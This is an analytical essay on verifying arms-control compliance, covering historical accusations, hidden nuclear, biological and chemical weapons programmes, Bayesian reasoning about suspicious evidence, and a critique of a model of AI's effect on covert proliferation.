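Washington's charge that Soviet nuclear tests were too large, withdrawn in 1990, rested on a measurement problem. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and both countries observed the limit although neither had ratified it. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty was stuck in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, using a formula based largely on tests in Nevada. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada weakens these waves, while the colder rock beneath the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carries them well. The same bomb would therefore produce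 a stronger signal in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

A small error in the correction for geology greatly changes the estimate of an explosion's power, because seismic magnitude is a logarithmic scale. Suppose magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in explosive power. If the rock adds 0.2 to the magnitude and analysts do not allow for it, they will overestimate the explosion by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85, and a lawful test of 100 kilotons will look like an unlawful one of 185 kilotons.

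The two governments settled the matter by measuring each other's nuclear tests. Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan that September. Each team ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Americans could compare this result with their seismic estimate of the same explosion. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, write that the joint experiments led both countries to new conclusions about what their instruments could do.

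Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, conclude that the talks of those years changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance and showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends. The accusation did not end the 150-kiloton limit, but it helped delay ratification until 1990. It was unusually easy to resolve because the accused state let the accuser in and the question had a numerical answer.

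The "yellow rain" accusation had neither advantage. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poisons made by fungi against people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Refugees had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some of them. An American laboratory had found the poisons on a leaf and stem from Cambodia.

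Other scientists soon found that the yellow spots consisted mostly of pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues argued that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes leave the nest in large numbers to defecate. In 1984 some of the group were caught in a shower of bee droppings in Thailand. British and American government laboratories tested many more samples and generally failed to find the poisons. American officials who went back to question witnesses could not confirm much of the earlier testimony.

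The United States never withdrew the charge. Some researchers still believe that chemical attacks of some kind took place, and bee droppings can explain the yellow spots but not every reported death. UN investigators could not settle the question, partly because they had no access to Laos or Cambodia. The accusation remains unproven, and its main physical evidence was very probably a mistake.

In August 1998 American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies suspected there was a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. Satellites had photographed a huge excavation with thousands of workers. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme, and a hidden reactor would have been a serious breach. North Korea denied the charge and demanded $300 million to allow a visit. The United States and North Korea agreed on access in March 1999, and the United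 States provided more food aid while denying that this was payment for the visit.

American inspectors went to Kumchang-ri that May and found a large network of empty, unfinished tunnels. The State Department announced that the site contained no reactor or plant for extracting plutonium, finished or unfinished, and that it was unsuitable for a reactor of the expected kind. A second visit in 2000 found nothing new. Sceptics could object that North Korea had had nine months to clear the tunnels, although it is hard to remove all trace of a reactor under construction. The satellite images were accurate, but analysts had wrongly inferred the purpose of the excavation from its size. The inspection cleared only that site, and North Korea was starting work elsewhere on another route to a bomb.

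The accusation against Iraq was the most damaging of the four. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the evidence for a nuclear programme was a set of aluminium tubes that most agencies thought were for enriching uranium, although experts at the US Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets. Much of the evidence for biological weapons came from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile weapons laboratories to German intelligence.

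UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited several hundred sites before the invasion in March 2003. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and questioned captured officials. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. The tubes were for rockets, and Curveball later admitted that he had invented his story.

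The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that analysts had based new judgements about Iraqi weapons on old ones without carrying over the doubts. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that US intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their prewar judgements about those weapons. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, found that ministers had presented the intelligence with more certainty than it justified. The US government already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, so the faulty intelligence was not the only cause of the war, but it made the war much easier to defend.

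### What a suspicious sign is worth

All four cases involved real observations that had innocent explanations. How much suspicion such an observation should raise depends on how often it would appear if the state were complying.

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating. A certain kind of excavation appears in 60% of cases in which a state is cheating and in 20% of cases in which it is complying. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 involve cheating, and 60 of these show the excavation. Of the 900 cases of compliance, 180 also show it. The excavation therefore appears in 240 cases, and only 60 of those, or 25%, involve cheating.

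That exceeds the 1-in-6 threshold at which the government in the stag-hunt example will arm, even though three-quarters of the states that set off such an alarm have done nothing wrong.

If inspections catch half of all cheaters, a clean inspection lowers suspicion only from 10% to about 5% for a state that has shown no suspicious sign. Of 1,000 such states, 950 would pass, including 50 undetected cheaters. A clean inspection does more to help a state that is already under suspicion.

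| What the observer has seen | Suspicion that the state is cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| A clean inspection | 5% |
| A suspicious sign | 25% |
| A suspicious sign, then one clean inspection | 14% |
| A suspicious sign, then two clean inspections | 8% |

One clean inspection brings the suspected state back to just below the 1-in-6 threshold. The last row assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of catching a cheater. A second inspection that covers the same places as the first adds very little.

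Suspicious signs can overlap in the same way. Two independent signs of this kind would raise suspicion from 10% to 50%, but two reports of the same sign should raise it only to 25%, the same as one report. Curveball's claims reached American analysts in about a hundred separate reports, so the evidence for mobile laboratories seemed to rest on far more than one man's word.

Analysts can also mislead themselves by looking more often. Before the Iraq war, they saw more tanker trucks at suspected chemical sites and concluded that activity was increasing. The Silberman–Robb commission found that the apparent increase might have resulted from satellites photographing the sites more often, and that the trucks could have had innocent uses. In the numerical example, suppose analysts make four independent checks by satellite and see the sign once. An analyst who counts only the sighting will put the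 chance of cheating at 25%, but one who also counts the three checks that found nothing will put it at 4%. That is lower than the estimate before anyone looked, because a cheater would probably have shown the sign more than once.

### When no result can reassure

Some analysts discount clean inspections altogether because they reason that a skilled cheater would have hidden the evidence. The Silberman–Robb commission found that American analysts working on Iraq often took missing evidence as a sign of deception. They had some excuse, because Iraq had deceived inspectors before 1991 and for several years afterwards.

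But an inspection that could raise suspicion must also be able to lower it. In the example, inspectors catch 50 of the 1,000 states, and suspicion of those rises from 10% to 100%. Suspicion of the other 950 has to fall to about 5% for the average to remain 10%. An analyst who would treat a discovery as proof of guilt but a clean result as meaningless is ignoring evidence of compliance. A clean result is meaningless only if inspectors had no chance of finding a violation.

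An analyst may go further and treat a clean result as suspicious in itself, which can be logical. Suppose honest states often have untidy records, so 80% of them pass a thorough audit without a discrepancy, while cheaters prepare carefully and 95% of them pass. A perfect audit then raises the estimated probability of cheating from 10% to about 12%, but the same analyst must accept that an untidy audit lowers it to about 3%. Iraq secretly destroyed weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records. Before the Iraq war, many officials took the resulting gaps in its paperwork as evidence of guilt and clean sites as evidence of concealment, so no evidence that Iraq could realistically have produced would have satisfied them.

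This is partly ordinary psychology. SIPRI warned in the 1980s that states, like individuals, tend to use evidence to confirm their existing attitudes. An agency can guard against this by writing down, before an inspection, which results would make it less suspicious and by how much. If its analysts can't name any, they will only be using the inspection to look for a justification for their suspicion.

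Failing to voice a justified suspicion is also dangerous. The 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk came from a secret Soviet weapons plant, but many Western scientists accepted the official story that tainted meat had caused it. Chayes (2021) describes the outbreak as a mystery until relations with Moscow thawed. A rule against voicing suspicions until they are certain would have protected the weapons programme.

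A government can reduce both errors by requiring more evidence for a public accusation than for a request to visit a suspected site. Suppose a request gains 2 points if the rival is cheating and loses 0.2 if it is honest. The request is then worthwhile whenever the probability of cheating exceeds about 9%. If an accusation would gain the same 2 points when true but lose 3 when false, it is worthwhile only above 60%. A 25% probability would therefore justify asking to see the tunnels at Kumchang-ri but not announcing that they contained a reactor.

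## How long have secret nuclear programmes stayed hidden?

Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all joined the NPT and then built nuclear facilities, or bought equipment for them, without telling the inspectors. In each case, several years passed before any foreign government had evidence of the hidden work, and proving it usually took several more.

How long a secret programme stayed hidden depends on what counts as suspicion. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 because it thought Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb. Iraq began its secret enrichment programme only afterwards, so in a sense the suspicion came before the programme. RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* similarly reports that American officials knew India and other states wanted nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but did not know how far they had got.

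The table therefore dates suspicion from the first foreign evidence of the hidden work itself, and proof from when the evidence convinced people other than the accuser.

| Hidden work | Start | First foreign suspicion | Public exposure | Proof | Years from start to suspicion | Years from suspicion to proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: enrichment | 1982 | About 1989 | 1991 | 1991 | 7 | 2 |
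| Libya: revived enrichment effort | 1995 | 2000 | 2003 | 2003 | 5 | 3 |
| Syria: reactor at Al Kibar | 2001 | 2005 | 2008 | 2011 | 4 | 6 |
| Iran: centrifuge programme | 1985 | About 1992 | 2002 | 2003 | 7 | 11 |
| Iran: Fordow enrichment plant | 2006 | About 2007 | 2009 | 2009 | 1 | 2 |

The hidden work went on for eight to 18 years before anyone proved it, leaving aside Fordow, which was one plant within a larger programme. Governments began to suspect it about halfway through that time. The start dates are the least reliable part of the table. Libya, for example, had already tried to enrich uranium in the 1980s, and counting from then would make its programme about 20 years old when it ended.

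### How the secrets came out

Iraq ran its programme under the name Petrochemical Project 3. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, in buildings near those that IAEA inspectors visited. In a declassified study published by the Wilson Center, the CIA found "no hard evidence" that Iraq was intent on a weapons capability, though it thought that seeking one would fit the country's regional ambitions. By 1989 Iraq's foreign purchases had convinced some analysts at the US Energy Department that a major effort was under way, but they did not know about its largest enrichment project.

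An Iraqi engineer who defected after the 1991 Gulf War told the Americans about a secret nuclear project in Iraq. In June 1991 inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying the project's equipment away while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. That September the inspectors found the nuclear programme's files in a Baghdad office building, and Iraqi forces held them in the car park for four days to try to get the papers back. The inspectors had powers that no treaty provides, because the Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country.

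Libya bought most of its equipment from a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme. There was therefore little for satellites to photograph, but outsiders could watch many suppliers. Lord Butler's official 2004 review of British intelligence reported that by 2000 Britain believed the network was supplying a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. A Malaysian company that made many of the parts said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 Western governments had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya on board. Libya had been talking secretly to Britain and the United States since March, and in December it renounced the programme and opened it to inspectors.

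Syria's reactor stood in a desert valley inside a plain building whose outer walls and roof disguised its shape. American officials said in 2008 that by 2005 they had seen signs of a Syrian project with North Korea in the area, and that they later found the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was. Photographs of the interior, which Israel obtained in 2007, showed that it was a reactor. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser article *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations* reports that US officials first learned of the reactor from the Israelis. Both accounts can be true if the Americans had noticed the project and the building but had not recognized the building as a reactor.

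Israel destroyed a building in Syria in September 2007, and Syria cleared the site and said it had been an ordinary military facility. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and found uranium particles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recounts that they also examined Syria's purchases, which included large quantities of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the bombing. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

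Iran meant its centrifuge work to be secret from the start. The IAEA obtained a letter of February 1987 in which the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation told the prime minister that the activities "should be treated fully confidentially". By about 1992 Western agencies had noticed Iranian purchases that pointed to enrichment, but the sites at Natanz and Arak were not public until an exiled opposition group named them in August 2002. Nine months later, according to the IAEA (2003), Iran told the agency for the first time that it intended to build a reactor at Arak.

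Inspectors were also interested in Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop disguised as a watch factory. Iran renovated it before letting them take samples, but they still found traces of enriched uranium. Iran then admitted testing centrifuges there, which explained an earlier discrepancy. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* reports that some uranium Iran had imported from China was missing, and that Iran had claimed it had leaked from its storage canisters.

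PBS (2003) reported that by November 2003 Iran had acknowledged 18 years of work on centrifuges and 12 on laser enrichment. A year later, the IAEA listed fifteen breaches of Iran's safeguards agreement since 1985, according to Security Council Report's *GOV/2004/83*.

This proved that Iran had hidden the work, but not what the work was for. The agency said in 2003 that it had no evidence linking the hidden activities to a weapons programme, and it later accepted that most of the highly enriched particles had probably arrived on second-hand imported parts. The agency and Iran were still exchanging letters about "possible military dimensions" in 2011 (IAEA, 2011). If proof had to include intent, the time shown for Iran in the table's last column would be much longer.

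### Fordow

Iran's second enrichment plant, under a mountain near Qom, came to light much faster. Iran told the IAEA about it in a letter on 21 September 2009. Western diplomats told Reuters that Iran did so after learning that American, British and French spies had found the plant (Heinrich, 2009, *IAEA sees risk Iran hiding more nuclear activity*). The three governments announced the discovery on 25 September (Iran Watch, 2009, *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*). American officials said they had been watching the site for several years.

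The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that when inspectors visited the plant that October, it was at an advanced stage of construction and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, but none had been installed. Iran said that it had faced threats of attack on Natanz and wanted a backup that would survive. It said it had assigned the site to the project in the second half of 2007.

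That date helped Iran's case, because in March 2007 it had stopped applying a rule that required it to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. The IAEA replied that Iran was still bound by the rule, so the late notice was a breach even if Iran's date was correct. The agency also had satellite images of construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told it that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. If those governments were right, Iran had broken the rule while it still accepted that the rule applied.

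The images do not show exactly when work on the enrichment plant began, because tunnels dug for one purpose can later serve another. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* found no renewed activity in a picture from June 2006 but building materials near the tunnel entrances in one from June 2007. Work on the plant therefore probably began between those dates, but it could have begun before or after Iran stopped applying the rule.

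Foreign governments had also given the IAEA detailed information about the plant's design, and inspectors found that it matched the plant. Such details are more likely to come from a person or a document than from a satellite. People and documents were also important in the other cases. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concluded that inspectors could verify declared stocks with high confidence but would have more difficulty with undeclared ones. The National Academies judged that the surest way to find a hidden store is for someone who knows about it to reveal it.

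Big construction projects seem to be harder to hide than research. Iran kept Fordow hidden for about three years, but it hid its earlier work in small workshops and laboratories for 18. Israel's reactor at Dimona, which broke no treaty, fits the pattern. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* records that the United States discovered the reactor in 1960, more than five years after Israel secretly committed itself to a nuclear programme but perhaps only two years after the digging began.

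### What the Additional Protocol changed

Before 1991 the IAEA's inspectors accounted for nuclear material at declared facilities, as governments had asked them to. No state is known to have diverted enough material for a bomb from a facility under these comprehensive safeguards. Iraq came closest. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to use its inspected reactor fuel in a weapon, but the Gulf War interrupted the work. Iraq's main weapons programme did not need that fuel, so even perfect accounting would not have revealed it.

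*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* collects experts' explanations of why negotiators accepted such a large gap. According to two of them, negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought few countries could produce nuclear material without outside help. The experts offer little documentary evidence for either explanation. Both assumptions were reasonable around 1970, but they were false for Iraq in the 1980s.

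The Additional Protocol expanded what states must report and where inspectors can go. A state that accepts it must report places and activities that may involve no nuclear material, including uranium mines, certain research, factories that make centrifuges and the other buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit the reported places, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country, although a state that cannot grant access may offer another way to resolve the question. At Tuwaitha, the protocol would have let inspectors ask to enter neighbouring buildings.

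Inspectors still need to know where to look, and the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret facilities. It depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which choose what to share. The IAEA spent about $150 million on all its verification work in 2022.

The protocol has hardly been tested. In the one important case, inspectors followed up suspicions about three undeclared places in Iran while Iran was applying the protocol, and at all three they found processed uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. No state is known to have secretly built or run a plant to produce nuclear material while the protocol was in force there.

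States that plan to cheat can decline the Additional Protocol, so a clean record among those that accept it would be likely even if its inspections were only moderately good. Libya and Syria had not accepted it when they hid their programmes. Iran signed it in December 2003, after its centrifuge work had become public, and stopped applying it in February 2006, the year construction at Fordow resumed.

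### Programmes that nobody found

Every programme in the table was eventually discovered, so the table is a poor guide to how long secret programmes last. In the earlier example, half of all covert programmes had a 30% chance of detection each year and nobody ever found the rest. A historian could list only the detected half, which would have lasted a little over three years on average, and could not tell from the list that the other half existed.

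The problem is worse for recent programmes. If two programmes began in 2020, and one took three years to discover while the other will take 15, only the first can appear in a table drawn up today. The average time to discovery for recent programmes will therefore look short even if hiding them has become no harder.

The same table leaves out false alarms such as Kumchang-ri, so it cannot show how often suspicions turn out to be right.

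There are some reasons to think few large programmes remain undiscovered. A state that wants the bomb for deterrence or prestige has to tell somebody it has one. Governments also fall, and their successors may disclose their secrets. In 1992 Romania's new government revealed that the communist regime had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium, which inspectors had missed. Such disclosures are valuable evidence because they do not depend on how well the previous government hid its work. So far they have exposed previously unknown experiments and parts of suspected programmes, but no finished arsenal in an NPT member.

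These reasons are weaker for a state that wants a weapon only as insurance. South Africa built six bombs before it joined the NPT, dismantled them and disclosed the programme in 1993. Other governments had suspected the programme since the 1970s but learned the size of the arsenal from South Africa. The Pentagon study that criticised American intelligence over Syria also cited a North Korean enrichment plant that went undetected until North Korea showed it to a visiting Stanford professor.

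Researchers have measured the accuracy of intelligence more often than the time detection took. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* uses declassified papers to compare American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. It finds that agencies habitually exaggerated only when they expected an arms race between rivals, and that more information did not by itself make their assessments more accurate.

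According to a British assessment from 1969, ministers would have six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere and longer for a full-scale underground test, but India could prepare a simple demonstration in secret. When India tested a device underground in 1974, the British had given no such warning. American intelligence overestimated some programmes and underestimated others, according to *Misunderestimation* (2006).

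*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Ordinary safeguards gave an early warning only in North Korea, where the first inspections showed that the state had processed more plutonium than it admitted. This gives a rough detection rate of one in seven, which is poor, but the inspectors were not looking for secret sites, and the count includes only programmes that became known.

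Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, estimate how often states start secret nuclear programmes. They count four that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, or about one every nine years. Excluding the two that began before 1991 leaves two, or about 0.06 a year, and they use 0.05 in their model. But they treat the number of programmes discovered as the number started. If other governments found only half of the programmes, the true rate would be twice as high. The count also omits Libya. Including it would raise the rate to about 0.09 a year, even if no programmes went undiscovered.

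### Whether new technology will help the hiders

According to Harvard's Belfer Center, Allison and Herzog's study examines whether AI could make covert programmes easier to hide. The study's model scores concealment at 20 and detection at 50 in 2025. The chance of catching a programme depends on the gap between the two scores. It is about 89% when detection is 5 points ahead and about 21% when concealment is 5 points ahead, and it never falls below 10%.

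Commercial technology then improves concealment along an S-shaped curve, while detection improves in occasional steps as governments react to crises. In the standard version of the model, detection improves in two small steps over ten years. With an ambitious investment programme, it improves in three larger steps, starting in the first year. Some runs also assume that states become up to four times as likely to attempt a secret programme once concealment is far ahead of detection.

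| How fast concealment technology doubles at first | Standard detection | Ambitious detection | Standard detection, states exploit the gap | Ambitious detection, states exploit the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The percentages are the chance of at least one undetected attempt to build a weapon within ten years. The ambitious programme almost eliminates this risk in the slow case but makes little difference in the fast one, unless states exploit the gap. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments should improve detection early, and that very rapid progress in AI would also require controlling the technology and reducing states' desire for nuclear weapons.

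The paper sensibly presents its model as a way to structure analysis and not as a prediction, since several results follow directly from the numbers chosen. In the model, a 30-point lead makes detection practically certain in 2025, even though Iran had hidden its centrifuge work for 18 years. The paper reports matching the model to the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90% of significant diversions, but that goal concerns declared material.

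Concealment can also reach a score of 120, while even the ambitious detection programme can score no higher than 82. In the fastest case, concealment passes 82 after about two years, so detection falls behind because of the limits assumed for each score.

One of the reported sensitivity tests also looks wrong. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases. But in their formula, the risk is proportional to the chance of escaping detection. That chance would fall only from 90% to 85%, so the risk should drop by about 6%.

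Suppliers exposed Libya's programme, and an engineer exposed Iraq's. Such exposure could become less likely if states used 3D printing to make parts at home and AI to replace some specialists, because fewer outsiders would handle their orders and fewer insiders could defect. But Allison and Herzog cite Alexander Montgomery's argument that states often struggle to absorb new technology into a nuclear programme. Even with advice from AI, they would still need to produce nuclear material, which usually takes large, detectable facilities.

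Detection is improving as well. Satellites that sense heat can help find reactors and enrichment plants, and software can search images and trade records for patterns that an analyst would miss. These tools will probably be better at finding plants than at finding small research teams, which were already harder to detect. The early stages of a programme may therefore become easier to hide, even if a full production plant remains difficult to conceal.

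### Which view the record favours

The record on nuclear weapons best supports the view that imperfect verification is enough. The four states hid their work for years, but none had a weapon when its programme was exposed. Spies, defectors and suppliers were mostly responsible for exposing the programmes, and inspectors confirmed what they had found. The margin was sometimes thin. Syria's reactor was almost complete when Israel identified it, and Iraq might well have built a bomb in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait and lost the war.

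Fordow gives some support to the view that inspection reveals too much. Iran's fear of an attack on Natanz was reasonable, as later strikes on its nuclear sites showed, and Fordow would have been easier to target if inspectors had known about it. The risk of attack better explains why Iran built the plant under a mountain than why it broke a reporting rule, since inspectors would have had to see the plant before it could lawfully operate.

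The last column of the table has the best evidence for the view that suspicion alone can end restraint. Other governments suspected that Iran was working on centrifuges for about 11 years before they could prove it, long enough for a frightened neighbour to start its own programme.

The case for imperfect verification would collapse if an NPT member turned out to have built a nuclear weapon without any foreign government suspecting it. Discovering that a country applying the Additional Protocol had run a secret enrichment plant for years would largely do the same, because it would show that the past quarter-century's record was clean only because inspectors had missed the cheating.

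## How were biological and chemical programmes hidden and exposed?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then built the largest biological weapons programme any state has attempted. It had large quantities of biological weapons years before anyone could prove it was cheating, whereas none of the four states that hid nuclear work from the IAEA had a nuclear weapon when that work was exposed.

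The table dates three biological and chemical programmes in the same way as the nuclear ones.

| Hidden work | Start | First foreign suspicion | Proof | Years from start to suspicion | Years from suspicion to proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: biological weapons after the convention | 1972 | About 1975 | 1992 | 3 | 17 |
| Iraq: biological weapons | 1985 | By 1990 | 1995 | 5 or fewer | 5 or more |
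| Syria: chemical weapons missing from its 2013 declaration | 2013 | 2014 | 2026 | 1 | 12 |

Foreign governments were mostly quicker to suspect these programmes than the nuclear ones, but slower to prove anything. Three cases can't establish a rule, but biological and chemical programmes may be harder to prove because a biological weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory, while uranium particles in a building that should contain none are hard to explain away. The date given for Syria also depends on the standard of proof, since sarin attacks in 2017 had already convinced many governments that its declaration was false.

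The Soviet programme reached a military scale long before other governments understood it, which is strong evidence against the view that imperfect verification is enough, at least for biological weapons. It is less clear what the Soviet Union gained, since a secret weapon can't deter anyone and there is no good evidence that the Soviets used these weapons in a war.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in the 1920s. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, trace its history over 65 years and put its staff at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers, spread across ministries, agencies and civilian research centres. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, its massive expansion started as Moscow was signing the Biological Weapons Convention, and work continued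 under the Russian Federation at least into the 1990s. Soviet officials apparently believed that the United States was secretly doing the same (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012).

Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, which the Soviet government created in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian organisation. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, describes Biopreparat's real purpose as managing a top-secret programme code-named Ferment. But Biopreparat also made vaccines and medicines, so its institutes had a genuine reason to employ microbiologists and order laboratory equipment. Many people who knew the work was secret were told by managers that it was for defence against foreign germ weapons. The armed forces had their own laboratories, including one in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg.

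Moscow meanwhile accused Washington of biological warfare. In testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives as *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg says this campaign began in 1949 and that all its accusations were fabricated.

By about 1975 American satellites had photographed several Soviet sites that analysts suspected of making biological weapons. The pictures showed guarded compounds but not what people were growing inside. The military laboratories attracted most of the suspicion. Western agencies knew little about Biopreparat, the larger part of the new effort, until one of its directors told them about it in 1989.

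### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Émigrés soon passed reports of an accident at a military laboratory to the West, and in March 1980 the United States publicly asked for an explanation. Soviet officials again blamed the meat.

Some of the doubts about the American account were reasonable. Matthew Meselson, the biologist from the "yellow rain" dispute, reviewed the intelligence for the US government. Most of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Meselson thought the lack of evidence of intestinal anthrax cast doubt on these sources. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April also told him he had noticed nothing unusual.

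Meselson kept asking to see the evidence himself, and he described one attempt in a 1986 memorandum, *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States with a detailed account blaming the outbreak on tainted meat, and he found it plausible. He was wrong, but he had no access to the city, the patients or the autopsies, and the people who did were lying to him or repeating a lie.

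Meselson finally reached Sverdlovsk in 1992. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Members of his team went door to door asking families where the dead had lived and worked. They had expected to be turned away, but Brickley, in *Matthew Meselson*, quotes him as saying that "Everybody gave them tea and cake."

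Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped the cases in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would have caused cases wherever people bought and ate it, and there is no reason those places would form a line downwind of the laboratory. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reports that the team also identified the day of the release.

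Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. The map is consistent with his explanation but can't confirm it.

The outbreak exposed one laboratory but gave Western governments no way to know how many others there were, and proof about even that laboratory came only 15 years later. The United States began formally accusing Moscow of breaching the convention in 1984, without waiting for that proof. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) begins its review of American findings with that year.

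### Pasechnik's defection and the failed visits

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a network of institutes and plants much larger than Western governments had imagined. Margaret Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev because they did not want to embarrass him while they were negotiating the end of the Cold War. Soviet officials denied everything but agreed to an exchange of visits.

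British and American specialists toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand, and during the visit they kept some rooms closed and gave evasive answers. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, largely because the equipment and the size of the buildings made no sense for the work their hosts described. They had no sample or document to prove this publicly. A Soviet team, including Alibekov, visited four American sites that December. Alibekov later wrote that he saw no sign of a weapons programme there. He left for the United States in 1992 and told American officials what he knew.

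After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in early 1992 and ordered an end to it that April. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the region's Communist Party chief.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let one another's experts visit non-military biological sites at any time, and to work out rules for visiting military ones. Western teams went to Russian institutes in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to British and American sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer did no weapons work and had trade secrets to protect, and American officials and companies disliked the visits. The three governments never agreed on rules for military sites, and the visits stopped. Russia's military laboratories, including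 the one in Sverdlovsk, have not admitted Western inspectors.

The Pfizer visits support the view that inspections reveal too much, because even innocent parties had something to lose. This is a weaker excuse for Russia's refusal, because its government had already admitted that the military laboratories had been breaking the convention. If the violations had stopped, it had an unusually strong reason to show this. Since 2021 the US State Department has charged in its annual compliance reports that Russia has an offensive biological programme, which Russia denies. Outsiders cannot check either claim, because the 1992 agreement failed to open the laboratories in question.

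### What Iraq's accounts left out

Iraq signed the biological convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, when the Security Council made ratification a condition of the Gulf War ceasefire. The Council also ordered Iraq to declare all its biological weapons, and Iraq replied that it had none. A few months later it admitted to a small military research programme, which it said was defensive.

UN inspectors had powers in Iraq that no inspectors had in the Soviet Union. They could go anywhere, return as often as they liked and demand records. They soon visited Al Hakam, an isolated and heavily guarded plant that Iraq said made animal feed. They had doubts, but nothing they saw there proved that the plant had made weapons.

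Inspectors made more progress by asking other governments what their companies had sold to Iraq. The answers showed that in the late 1980s Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria. Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year, so they had enough for almost two centuries. Iraq said that the health ministry had ordered too much. When inspectors looked for the growth medium, about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq said that looters had taken it from hospital stores during the unrest of 1991.

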